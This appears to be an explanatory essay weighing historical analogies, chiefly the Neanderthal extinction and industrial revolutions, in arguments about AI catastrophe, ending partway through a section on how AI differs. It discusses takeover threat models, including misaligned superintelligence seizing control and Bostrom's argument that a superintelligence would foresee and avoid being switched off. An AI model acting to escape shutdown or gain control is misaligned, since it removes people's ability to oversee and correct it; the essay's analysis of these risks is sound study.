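# Historical analogies and the case for AI catastrophe: Neanderthals, industrial revolutions and the choice of precedent

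## The argument for AI catastrophe and the use of historical analogies

An AI catastrophe is an event in which artificial intelligence (AI) causes the death of a large share of humanity or permanently removes human control of the future. No such event has happened, so nobody can estimate its likelihood by counting earlier ones. Both sides of the debate therefore draw on other parts of history. Those who fear a catastrophe point out that modern humans replaced the Neanderthals, and that farming and industry each remade the world. Skeptics answer that new technologies have spread slowly, that societies have adapted to them, and that earlier alarms proved false.

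George Pitcher's *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026) sides with the doubters and describes the timeline of technology as "littered with apocalyptic warnings". Several years earlier, the computer scientist Stuart Russell had collected arguments of this kind in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had likened the fear of killer robots to that of the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. Others reasoned that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore never will, which Russell thought hardly worth refuting. But Russell also appealed to the past, pointing to chimpanzees, which survive only because humans allow it, and to the species that humans have already wiped out.

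People in this debate have different events in mind. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI pursue the goals people intend, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10% (Franzen, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, 2026). An existential catastrophe is slightly broader and includes both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, counts a collapse only if world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population below one million, for at least a million years, beginning before 2100. An AI-made plague that killed half of humanity would be a catastrophe but would not in itself meet that standard. Permanent loss of control need not kill anyone. These differences affect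 the choice of precedent, because Neanderthals are extinct, while gorillas survive but have no say in what happens to them.

### The second species argument

Humans control the planet because their intelligence lets them organise complex societies and use advanced technology. AI may eventually surpass them at the very tasks by which they keep that control. If such AI did not want to obey, humanity might become "only Earth's second most powerful 'species'". Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls this the second species argument. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle a wide range of cognitive tasks and not just one narrow job.) Ngo defends a version with four premises. Without a concerted effort to prevent it, he argues, there is a significant chance that:

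1. People will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. These AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned, which is to say that they will conflict with what humans want.
4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

Each premise assumes the earlier ones, so doubts accumulate. Someone who gave each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). At 50% per premise, the figure drops to about 6%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how two people can both find every premise plausible and still disagree widely about the conclusion.

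*The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out much the same steps as Ngo. Ngo stops at the loss of control, but MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods.

Russell calls the worry the gorilla problem. In *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage that appears in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, he defined it as the problem of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Campanella (2024) explains the name. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise, by pure chance, to the lineage that led to humans. That lineage evolved much bigger brains and came to dominate the world, leaving the physically stronger gorillas at its margins. Russell explained the comparison again in December 2025, on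 The Diary Of CEO's podcast episode *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025).

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, reduced the argument to three steps: intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species; humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence; they therefore face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities more powerful than themselves. By power he means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. He found the same thought in a 1951 lecture by the mathematician Alan Turing, who told a Manchester audience that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". Russell thinks a conflict could arise without malice or consciousness in the machine, if a highly competent system has a fixed objective that leaves out something its designers cared about. This is a reason to believe Ngo's third premise that depends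 on how engineers build AI, not on an analogy with apes.

Most objections concern the link between intelligence and control. AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about AI risk, lists several. One is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious sense. Another is that calculators do arithmetic better than any human but control no one, so "cognitive ability" is too broad a term until someone specifies which abilities matter. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, went further and argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, and that this has done them little good. I think this reply refutes Kelly's claim, but it doesn't identify which abilities bring control.

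A more serious objection is that humans owe their position to culture, the knowledge they store and pass on, rather than to individual brainpower. This weakens any version of the argument that compares one brain with another. It is a weaker objection to Ngo's version, which already attributes human control to coordination and technology. Ngo also expects AIs to copy themselves and learn from one another on the way to superintelligence. The disagreement is then about whether AIs can build up and share knowledge as human societies do. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* adds the historical objection that powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually regained independence. This is a competing analogy, and choosing between the two requires some idea of what makes an analogy good.

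### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of an argument by analogy: a known case resembles a new case in certain respects and has some further feature, so the new case has that feature too, or one like it. The conclusion does not follow with certainty. Kenny Easwaran, reviewing *By Parallel Reasoning*, a book on the subject, observes that analogies are much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments. People do not yet understand superintelligence well enough to use anything better, and Easwaran notes that they typically use analogies in fields they understand this poorly.

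Some analogies still succeed. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing meperidine, a compound with a structure similar to morphine's, and noticed that it made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests on animals and humans showed that it was an effective painkiller. The philosopher Thomas Reid used a weaker analogy in 1785, when he argued that other planets may well have inhabitants because they, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. These similarities were just as real, but rotation and moons explain only a little about why Earth has life, whereas a drug's structure helps to produce its effects.

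In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse turned this difference into a rule that the shared features must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over to the new case. She added that the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to the old one. Paul Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, similarly asks for a clear relationship that can be generalised. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. To answer the gorilla problem, a critic therefore has to find a difference in the relations, not just point out that computers are not animals.

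Hesse wrote analogies out in two columns, and the gorilla problem fits her layout well:

| Known case: humans and gorillas | New case: AI and humans |
|---|---|
| Humans far exceed gorillas in cognitive ability | AI would far exceed humans (premise 1) |
| Humans pursue large-scale goals | AI would pursue large-scale goals (premise 2) |
| Human goals conflict with the needs of gorillas, for instance over land | AI's goals would conflict with human ones (premise 3) |
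| Humans control the future of gorillas | AI would control the future of humans (premise 4) |

Schaumann could examine both of his drugs, but here only the left-hand column describes something that has already happened. The right-hand column consists of forecasts. The gorilla comparison can support at most the step from the first three rows to the last, from greater ability and conflicting goals to control. Evidence for the first three rows has to come mainly from the study of AI. Ngo concedes that the evolution of human intelligence and the development of AI "aren't fully analogous", but defends the comparison by arguing that humans are the best available example of general intelligence.

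Hesse's causal rule may be too strict. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He based this on a dozen properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, though he knew of no causal connection between those properties and the attraction. He then called for an experiment. Nobody can safely run an experiment to see how an AI takeover would turn out, so an argument from history to AI depends much more on its account of causes.

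### Possibility, base rate and mechanism

An argument can use historical cases in three ways. Suppose a friend plans to open a restaurant on a street where another one has just closed. The closure proves that a restaurant there can fail, because a single case is enough to establish that something is possible.

To learn how likely failure is, the friend needs to count past cases. Suppose 50 restaurants opened in the town over the past ten years and 20 of them closed within three years. The 50 restaurants are a reference class, the set of past cases with which we group a new case to estimate how likely an outcome is. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class, here 20 in 50, or 40%. If five of the 50 were on the friend's own street and four of those closed, the narrower class gives a base rate of 80%. Both rates are correct, but the friend still has to decide which to trust.

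The friend can also ask why the last restaurant closed. If it closed because customers had nowhere to park, that is a mechanism, and it threatens the new restaurant only if the new customers will also come by car.

All three uses occur in the debate about AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoted by AI Impacts, comes close to claiming a bare possibility when he says that "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He calls the second species argument an intuition pump and "very far from airtight logic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such arguments, which aim only to show that an idea deserves to be taken seriously, from arguments that assign it a probability, and cautions that translating between the two is difficult. Claims about how often more intelligent species have driven out less intelligent ones are claims about a base rate. The argument that machines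 have never killed millions, and so probably won't, also relies on a base rate, although a count of zero does not make the probability zero. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the analogy to look for a mechanism. In 2015 he asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this.

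Each use of an analogy requires different evidence. One well-documented case can show that an outcome is possible. Estimating a base rate requires a set of cases that were not chosen for their outcomes. Establishing a mechanism requires knowing what caused the result and having some reason to expect the same cause to operate between AI and humans. Every case in the following sections, from the Neanderthals to electricity, is assessed against all three requirements, and a case that meets one may fail the others.

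### Recent and long-run history

A count also needs a starting date. Anyone who regards AI as one more technology would naturally start with the Industrial Revolution, which began roughly 250 years ago. The period since then has plentiful records and many inventions. By Russell's figures, world output per person rose about tenfold between 1820 and 2010 as factories, railways, electricity and computers arrived, and humans remained in control throughout.

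Long-run history covers the roughly 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, of which recent history makes up less than a thousandth. It suits those who regard AI as a new kind of agent and not merely a new tool. For much of that time, modern humans shared the world with other hominins (species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees), all of which have since disappeared. The evidence is thinner than for recent history, and for most of the period it consists of bones, stone tools and DNA.

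Forecasters have divided along similar lines. The sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues recruited tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. The two periods differ in content as well as length. A period with only one hominin left provides no evidence of how often one hominin displaces another, and the Stone Age provides none of how quickly factories adopt new machines.

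## How the Neanderthals and other early humans disappeared

Archaeologists know more about the Neanderthals than about any other extinct hominin. The Neanderthal and modern human lineages separated around 500,000 years ago. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago, and some reached the Altai mountains of Siberia. They made sophisticated tools, decorated their bodies and probably buried their dead. By about 40,000 years ago they had vanished from nearly all of this range, leaving modern humans, who had evolved in Africa, as the only humans there.

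### Dates and overlap

The Neanderthals probably disappeared between 41,000 and 39,000 years ago, a range that Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, take from earlier dating work. A few groups may have lasted longer. *Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* (2020) dates the Neanderthals' disappearance from southern Iberia to perhaps 36,000 years ago, before modern humans had settled there. Such late dates can easily be wrong, because a trace of modern carbon makes an old bone look thousands of years younger. One bone from Goyet, a cave in Belgium, gave a radiocarbon date of 37,000 to 36,000 years. Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, found that its mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only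 from their mothers, was identical to that of another Goyet bone dated to 43,000 to 42,000 years. Varnish on the first bone probably made it look younger.

Estimates of how long Neanderthals overlapped with modern humans differ, partly because they cover different areas. Live Science's *Did we kill the Neanderthals?* gives 2,600 to 7,000 years for Europe. Amadei and colleagues prefer longer estimates of 10,000 to 15,000 years in Europe and 20,000 or more across the whole area of contact. That area includes the Levant, along the eastern Mediterranean, where the first interbreeding may have happened 250,000 years ago.

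Modern humans were in northwestern Europe from around 47,000 years ago, but the dates of bone tools suggest that they never overlapped with Neanderthals in Belgium (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026, *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*). Elsewhere the two groups met and had children. All 13 modern human genomes from Eurasia that are more than 40,000 years old contain Neanderthal DNA, and four of those people had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back.

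Amadei and colleagues sort the proposed causes of the disappearance into four groups: demographic weakness, a changing environment, competition with modern humans, and absorption through interbreeding. Several causes may have worked together, but modellers often isolate one to see whether it would have been enough alone.

### Demographic weakness

The Neanderthal population was always small, with estimates ranging from 5,000 to 70,000 people spread over a vast area. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) used simulations to test whether low numbers alone could have caused the Neanderthals' extinction. They gave the simulated Neanderthals the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers, so that the result would not depend on any inferiority, and left out competition with modern humans. They then added three hazards that conservation biologists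 look for in endangered animals: inbreeding; chance variation in births, deaths and the sex ratio; and the Allee effect, the tendency of small populations to reproduce more slowly because mates and helpers are hard to find.

Inbreeding alone did little. At the levels of harmful genes that geneticists have estimated for modern humans, it threatened only populations that began with 50 people. The Allee effect was far more dangerous. Vaesen and colleagues wrote the share of women who give birth in a given year as

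share = p₀ × N / (N + A)

where N is the size of the population, p₀ is the share in a population large enough to escape the problem, and A is the strength of the effect. They set p₀ at one third, or one birth every three years. For a population of 1,000, all ten of their 10,000-year simulations ended in extinction once A reached 301. The share of women giving birth then falls to about a quarter, so the gap between births grows from three years to four. Among recent hunter-gatherers the gap ranges from 2.3 to 5.4 years, which makes four years quite ordinary.

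In the model Anna Degioanni and colleagues published in *Living on the edge* (2019), a fall of less than 1.5% in the survival of the youngest children was also enough to cause extinction in under 2,000 years.

These results show how little it would have taken to drive Neanderthals extinct, but they don't establish that Neanderthals died out this way. Nobody has an estimate of A for Neanderthals. It is also unclear how such a vulnerable species could have survived for several hundred thousand years beforehand. Vaesen and colleagues reply that a small population can survive by luck for a very long time. They add that modern humans may have hastened the extinction simply by settling between Neanderthal groups and isolating them.

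Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, included modern humans in their model but gave them no advantage. The model starts with bands of modern humans in Africa and bands of Neanderthals in Europe and the Levant, and assumes that the two did not interbreed. At each step, a randomly chosen band dies out and is replaced by a copy of another band from the same region, regardless of species. Occasionally a band from Africa migrates to Europe and joins this random process there.

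The numbers of Neanderthals and modern humans in Europe then drift up and down at random. If modern humans die out there, new migrants can replace them, whereas the Neanderthals' extinction is permanent. As long as migration runs only from Africa to Europe, the Neanderthals always die out eventually, however few the migrants.

The harder test of Kolodny and Feldman's model is whether Neanderthals disappear in the time available. Kolodny and Feldman assumed that Neanderthals and modern humans overlapped for 12,000 years. If Europe could feed 5,000 people in bands of 50, they could reject the model only if a territory changed hands less than once in about 500 years. With a shorter overlap, territories would have to change hands more often. Vaesen and colleagues object that the model still assumes the two groups competed for the same habitats, even though it gives neither an advantage.

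### Climate

Neanderthals had already lived through several ice ages, so anyone who attributes their disappearance to climate has to explain what was different about the last one. In *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, Degioanni, Cabut and colleagues (2025) used 123 Neanderthal sites and a climate simulation to estimate where Neanderthals could have lived in five successive periods. Highly suitable land grew from 2.2% of the study area in the first period to 3.5% in the fourth. On a stricter definition, it shrank from 1.6% to 1% during a cold spell between 69,000 and 64,000 years ago, then stayed fairly level.

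Fotiadou and colleagues reach a bleaker result with a habitat model that draws on a larger archaeological database. In their model, the Neanderthals' potential range was shrinking over the long run and reached a low about 65,000 years ago. They also cite earlier work in which the range was smallest at the very end of the Neanderthals' existence. Degioanni and colleagues' analysis stops at 50,000 years ago, so it cannot rule out that climate harmed the Neanderthals in their last ten thousand years.

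The best evidence for those years is regional. Shao, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads*, simulated Neanderthals and modern humans in Spain and Portugal. In the simulation, Neanderthals were already declining and lived mostly in coastal refuges when modern humans arrived around 42,000 years ago. A severe cold phase several thousand years earlier had probably sped up the decline. The two groups still had enough contact in the north for perhaps 2% to 6% admixture. The simulation depends on where archaeologists have happened to find sites, and some of the sites used to train it may have been empty by the period in question.

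### Competition

Ecologists hold that two species with exactly the same needs cannot live side by side indefinitely, a rule that *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (2023) calls the competitive exclusion principle. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, argued that it applied to Neanderthals and modern humans. They combined data from archaeological sites with climate simulations and found that the two groups used similar habitats. During one mild phase the Neanderthals' range in southwestern Europe shrank southwards, although the climate would have let them stay. Modern humans were expanding then, and Banks and colleagues concluded that this expansion had pushed the Neanderthals out.

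In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate scientist Axel Timmermann tested the rival causes in one computer model. It simulated Neanderthals and modern humans as they migrated, competed for food and interbred in a rapidly changing climate. In the simulations, abrupt climate swings mattered in northern Europe but were not a major cause overall. The model produced a realistic extinction only when Timmermann made modern humans considerably better than Neanderthals at exploiting scarce food.

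Researchers can only guess at the source of that advantage. Archaeology Magazine's *Computer Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* (2020) lists Timmermann's possible explanations as better hunting techniques, stronger immune systems and higher birth rates. In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki had proposed culture instead. In their model, two species with equal brains compete, and each one's level of culture affects how large a population it can sustain. A small group of newcomers can displace a larger resident population in the model if its cultural lead is large enough.

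Vaesen and colleagues criticize competition models of this kind, including Gilpin's, pointing out that a model that assumes modern humans were superior will naturally show Neanderthals dying out. This criticism applies less to Timmermann, who also tested settings without a large advantage for modern humans and found that they failed to reproduce the extinction. But his result holds only within his own model, and Kolodny and Feldman obtained a complete replacement with no advantage at all. The outcome depends a lot on how a model handles the arrival of new migrants.

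Direct evidence that modern humans were superior to Neanderthals is patchy. Live Science reports that archaeologists have found no unambiguous long-range weapons made by Neanderthals, whereas modern humans had projectiles. Laboratory-grown brain tissue with Neanderthal-like features forms fewer connections than its modern human equivalent, but this does not show how a Neanderthal thought or hunted. Neanderthal pendants and engravings suggest considerable intelligence.

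There is even less evidence of killing. A Neanderthal skull from St. Césaire in France has a fracture from a sharp implement, and a man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq had a stab wound in his ribs, but nobody can tell whether the attackers were modern humans or other Neanderthals. New diseases are another possibility, but Degioanni and colleagues found in *Living on the edge* that an epidemic bad enough to cut infant survival by 10% would have ended the Neanderthals much faster than the archaeological record suggests. They also doubted that disease or violence could have reached all of such a thinly spread population.

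### Absorption by interbreeding

Perhaps the Neanderthals did not die out in the usual sense and merged into a much larger population. Amadei and colleagues worked out how this could happen without anyone being fitter than anyone else. They picture Neanderthal groups of constant size that receive small parties of modern humans at intervals. The newcomers take the place of a fixed fraction χ of the group, everyone interbreeds, and some time later the next party arrives. The supply of newcomers never runs out. After j rounds, the share of Neanderthal gene variants left is

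(1 − χ)ʲ

Amadei and colleagues estimated how long it would take for 99% of people to carry only the modern human version of a given gene. If newcomers arrived every 50 to 150 years and made up between 0.8% and 8% of the group each time, it would take 10,000 to 30,000 years.

A steady inflow of newcomers gradually dilutes a group's original ancestry. Suppose that newcomers replace 0.5% of the group's ancestry in every 25-year generation. The shares below are the original ancestry that remains, calculated as 0.995 raised to the number of generations.

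| Years of contact | Generations | Original ancestry left |
|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 104 | 59% |
| 7,000 | 280 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 400 | 13% |
| 30,000 | 1,200 | 0.2% |

The first two rows use the shorter estimates of the overlap in Europe. After 7,000 years of replacement at this rate, a quarter of the original ancestry would remain. To reduce it to 0.5% in that time, newcomers would have to replace about 1.9% per generation, nearly four times as much. The slow version of the process therefore works only if the overlap was long.

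Ancient DNA is a more serious problem for the model. If dilution had been going on for thousands of years, late Neanderthals should have had plenty of modern human ancestry. Geneticists now have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived less than 50,000 years ago, and Bossoms Mesa and colleagues report no sign of a recent modern human ancestor in any of them. DNA from a recent ancestor comes in long unbroken stretches, and the longest candidate stretch they found in the ten individuals they tested was less than half the expected length.

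Amadei and colleagues acknowledge an earlier version of this problem, which is that a late Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia had less modern human ancestry than one who lived in the Altai some 80,000 years earlier. They suggest that geography or culture isolated some groups, and that the skeletons geneticists still recognise as Neanderthal come from those groups. This is possible, but each new genome that lacks the expected ancestry makes it less plausible.

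Chris Stringer of the Natural History Museum in London has a version that fits the genomes better. He told BBC Science Focus, for *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger*, that late Neanderthals may have been losing fertile people to modern human groups without gaining any in return. The children would have grown up among modern humans, which would explain why early modern humans carried Neanderthal DNA but no modern human DNA has been found in late Neanderthals. Interbreeding would then have shrunk the Neanderthal population rather than diluted it, worsening any demographic weakness.

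### New evidence from 2026

In March 2026, Fotiadou and colleagues published a comparison of mitochondrial DNA from 59 Neanderthals, ten of them newly sequenced. Older European Neanderthals belonged to several maternal lineages, but 20 of the 22 from the last phase belonged to a single lineage, which began to branch out about 65,000 years ago (statistical range 76,000 to 56,000). Archaeological sites from that time cluster in southwestern France. Fotiadou and colleagues infer that most European Neanderthals died out in a glacial period and that survivors from this refuge repopulated the continent.

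They also estimated that the population later fell sharply, starting about 44,500 years ago and reaching its lowest point around 42,000 years ago. The fall came after modern humans had reached Europe, which may point to a link, but all four explanations predict some decline before extinction. Mitochondrial DNA also traces only the female line, and a lineage can disappear simply because some mothers had no daughters. A full account of the earlier turnover will need more DNA from cell nuclei.

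In June, Bossoms Mesa and colleagues reported genetic data from 27 Neanderthal remains found at ten sites in Belgium and France, most of them in the Meuse basin. Some of the bones belong to the same person, and Nature Asia's *The genetic diversity of the last northwestern Neanderthals* (2026) reports at least 11 distinct individuals. The well-preserved remains included no close relatives. One individual from Goyet, who lived about 45,000 years ago, yielded a genome good enough to test for inbreeding. A child of close relatives inherits long stretches of identical DNA from both parents. Neanderthals from the Altai have many such stretches, but the one from Goyet had no excess of them.

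The team then compared early and late Neanderthals on three measures of harmful mutations and found no significant increase over time. This counts against the idea that the species slowly deteriorated. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* (2019) had offered evidence for that idea from the bones of a single family. The result is much weaker evidence against the model of Vaesen and colleagues, who had already concluded that inbreeding alone was probably not enough to cause the extinction. Bossoms Mesa told ScienceAlert that the results "do not rule out the possibility of demographic vulnerability". One high-quality genome from one cave also cannot represent the Neanderthals of a whole continent.

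The two genetic studies seem to disagree about how isolated the late Neanderthals were. Cosimo Posth, who worked on both, told Live Science in *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'* that the groups which spread out from France were probably not well connected with each other. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found substantial connections within northwestern Europe. Both could be right if groups mixed only with their neighbours. Low genetic diversity across Europe could be a legacy of the bottleneck 65,000 years ago rather than a sign of continued inbreeding.

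The third study, published in February by the anthropologist Ariane Burke and colleagues, examines the links between groups. According to St-Cyr-Leroux (2026), in *Why Did the Neanderthals Disappear?*, the researchers mapped habitats suitable for Neanderthals and modern humans between 60,000 and 35,000 years ago. They then looked for core regions, areas large and productive enough to support a stable population and connected to others like them. Neanderthal core regions were more weakly linked than those of modern humans, especially in central and eastern Europe, though stronger links in Iberia may have helped groups there survive longer. Linked groups can learn from their neighbours where the herds have gone, or move in with them after a bad winter.

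Burke and colleagues concluded that neither climate nor competition alone explains the extinction, and that the mix of causes varied by region. Sudden, unpredictable swings in climate mattered more in their models than steady cold. However, they mapped connections between habitats, not people, so the maps show only where networks could have formed more easily. They also based the size of a group's territory on records of much more recent hunter-gatherers.

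### Other hominins and lost groups of *Homo sapiens*

At least four hominins besides Neanderthals survived into roughly the last 120,000 years and then disappeared. There is very little evidence about most of them.

| Hominin | Where | Latest known traces | Contact with modern humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denisovans | Siberia, Tibet and probably Southeast Asia | Probably less than 50,000 years ago, but poorly dated | Established from DNA |
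| *Homo floresiensis* | The island of Flores, Indonesia | Bones about 60,000 years old, stone tools about 50,000 | Not established |
| *Homo luzonensis* | The island of Luzon, Philippines | At least 50,000 years ago, perhaps much earlier | Not established |
| Late *Homo erectus* | Java, Indonesia | About 110,000 years ago | Not established |

Geneticists identified the Denisovans, close relatives of the Neanderthals, in 2010. People in Oceania today carry some Denisovan DNA, so Denisovans and modern humans certainly met, but nobody knows how the Denisovans disappeared. Based on the dates, the two small-bodied island species could have met modern humans, who were then spreading through the region. However, nobody has recovered DNA from either species or found clear signs that they lived alongside modern humans. *Homo erectus* on Java seems to have disappeared before modern humans arrived.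 The evidence therefore does not establish that modern humans caused all of these disappearances.

Some populations of modern humans also died out. Groups of *Homo sapiens* lived in the Levant more than 100,000 years ago, but Amadei and colleagues report that their lineages are now thought to have disappeared. Other groups were lost during the later expansion that eventually succeeded. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues include in their comparison several early modern humans whose populations contributed little ancestry to people alive today. The population geneticist Fernando Villanea told Live Science that Neanderthals "went extinct in places all the time" and that other Neanderthals then moved in. Local extinction was a normal risk for small bands of any human species, but about 40,000 years ago no other Neanderthals replaced those who had died out.

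### What is agreed and what is disputed

Few researchers now doubt that the Neanderthals were thinly spread and vulnerable, that they interbred with modern humans, or that their fate varied by region. Modern humans found some regions empty and lived near Neanderthals in others. Sang-Hee Lee, a biological anthropologist, told Live Science that "one overarching theory" can no longer explain why the Neanderthals went extinct.

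Researchers still dispute the role of modern humans. Vaesen and colleagues think that their arrival hastened an extinction that would probably have happened eventually. Timmermann, in a statement from the IBS Center for Climate Physics, called it "the first major extinction caused by our own species". The timing suggests that modern humans played a substantial role. Neanderthals lasted about 390,000 years. If they had been equally likely to vanish at any point in that span, the chance that they would vanish within a given 5,000-year period would be just over 1%. This estimate is crude, because the risk was surely higher in some periods than in others, and a change in climate might have both helped modern humans move in and driven Neanderthals out, but it is still hard to treat the arrival of modern humans as a coincidence.

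The timing of the Neanderthals' disappearance doesn't show how the newcomers replaced them. The newcomers could have been better hunters, had wider networks of allies, or kept arriving in larger numbers. The models can account for the disappearance with any of these explanations, and some can do so with no difference in ability. An advantage in intelligence matters most for the comparison with AI, but it is among the hardest explanations to test, because researchers have to infer it from surviving tools and ornaments, which can be interpreted in more than one way.

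## What the fate of the Neanderthals shows about AI

Nick Bostrom's question about the Neanderthals and the off switch was a reply to people who thought anyone could shut down a dangerous computer. He treated Neanderthals and modern humans as adversaries. AI Impacts also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has predicted conflict between any two species that both want to be dominant when only one can be.

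Bostrom and Altman describe a contest between opponents who are aware of each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expects something closer to an accident. In an interview that Cal Newport discusses in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky told the journalist Ezra Klein that people who build a skyscraper where an ant heap stood are not trying to kill the ants. Torres (2017) also uses the ant analogy in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, and attributes the ants' deaths to the builders' greater power and different goals.

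The archaeology fits this version better than Bostrom's, because there is very little evidence of killing and nobody could have planned a replacement that took thousands of years. A band of modern humans could settle in a good valley without intending to replace the Neanderthals as a species. If enough bands did so and the Neanderthals never got their valleys back, the Neanderthals would have been replaced just as if they had lost a war.

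### What each explanation of the extinction implies

However the Neanderthals died out, their disappearance shows that a population of intelligent, tool-making humans can vanish while a closely related one spreads. People who cite the case in arguments about AI usually want to show that a more capable group can displace a less capable one. It shows this only if modern humans were more capable than the Neanderthals and displaced them for that reason.

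| Main cause of the extinction | Did modern humans need greater ability? | Closest counterpart with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small, scattered population | No | None while humanity numbers in the billions |
| Steady one-way migration | No | AIs that keep arriving in roles people used to fill |
| Climate | No | None |
| Competition | Yes, at getting scarce food | AIs that are better at getting land, energy or money |
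| Absorption | No | People who merge with machines |

If Neanderthals died out mainly because there were so few of them, hardly anything about their extinction applies to AI. Even by the highest estimate of the Neanderthal population, more than 100,000 times as many people are alive today. An AI would already have caused a catastrophe by the time the human population was small enough for people to have trouble finding mates.

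Kolodny and Feldman's model of one-way migration is less reassuring, because newcomers with no advantage prevailed simply by continuing to arrive. Something similar could happen if companies kept giving AIs work and decisions that people used to handle and rarely took them back, even if the AIs were no smarter than the people they replaced. However, companies can decide to stop, while nobody was in charge of migration out of Africa.

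Competition, the cause favoured in Timmermann's model, best supports the argument. Someone worried about AI can argue that if an advantage in getting food was enough to displace the Neanderthals, a superintelligence's much larger advantage should be more than enough to displace humans. That inference is sound only if ability affected the outcome, and the advantage in Timmermann's model need not have come from intelligence.

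In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) doubts that intelligence helps a species survive over evolutionary time. Mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. Neanderthals, who had large brains and bred slowly, fit this pattern, as do modern humans. AIs don't, because software can be copied quickly, so the finding gives no reason to expect them to be fragile. Klotz also worries that intelligent beings gain the power to change their surroundings faster than they can predict the results. That concern would apply even to an AI whose goals matched human ones.

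Some people welcome the prospect of a similar absorption with AI. Altman has called a merger of humans and machines "probably our best-case scenario", whether through electrodes in the brain or close friendship with a chatbot. But the genetic process that Amadei and colleagues modelled has no direct equivalent, because an AI and a person cannot have children together as Neanderthals and modern humans could.

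Some people take their base rate from the whole human family tree rather than from the Neanderthals alone. A commenter on *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* argues that humans "out-competed, displaced, and extinguished" every other large-brained social ape of the past seven million years. On this view, if AI becomes a serious ecological competitor, humanity will probably go extinct as *Ardipithecus*, *Paranthropus* and *Homo habilis* did.

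This count doesn't work because modern humans cannot have displaced those three, which vanished long before *Homo sapiens* existed. Of the hominins that disappeared later, only the Neanderthals and the Denisovans are known to have met modern humans. Both disappeared, a rate of 100%, but these are only two cases, and the two groups were close relatives who met the same newcomers in the same period.

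The rate also depends on what counts as a case, so this history does not yield a probability for AI. If each regional encounter is a separate case, the newcomers did not always prevail, because some early groups of *Homo sapiens* in the Levant died out while Neanderthals lived on for tens of thousands of years. If the two lineages first interbred 250,000 years ago, they had been in occasional contact for some 210,000 years before the Neanderthals disappeared.

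### How AI differs from the first modern humans in Europe

The most obvious difference is that Neanderthals did not make *Homo sapiens*, whereas AI companies choose what their systems learn from, test them and retrain them when something goes wrong. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think this gives people a great deal of control. Natural selection can shape behaviour only through the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, adjusts every parameter of a network directly. They compare this training to raising a child, who will very likely come to think it immoral to lend money at interest if everyone around them thinks so.

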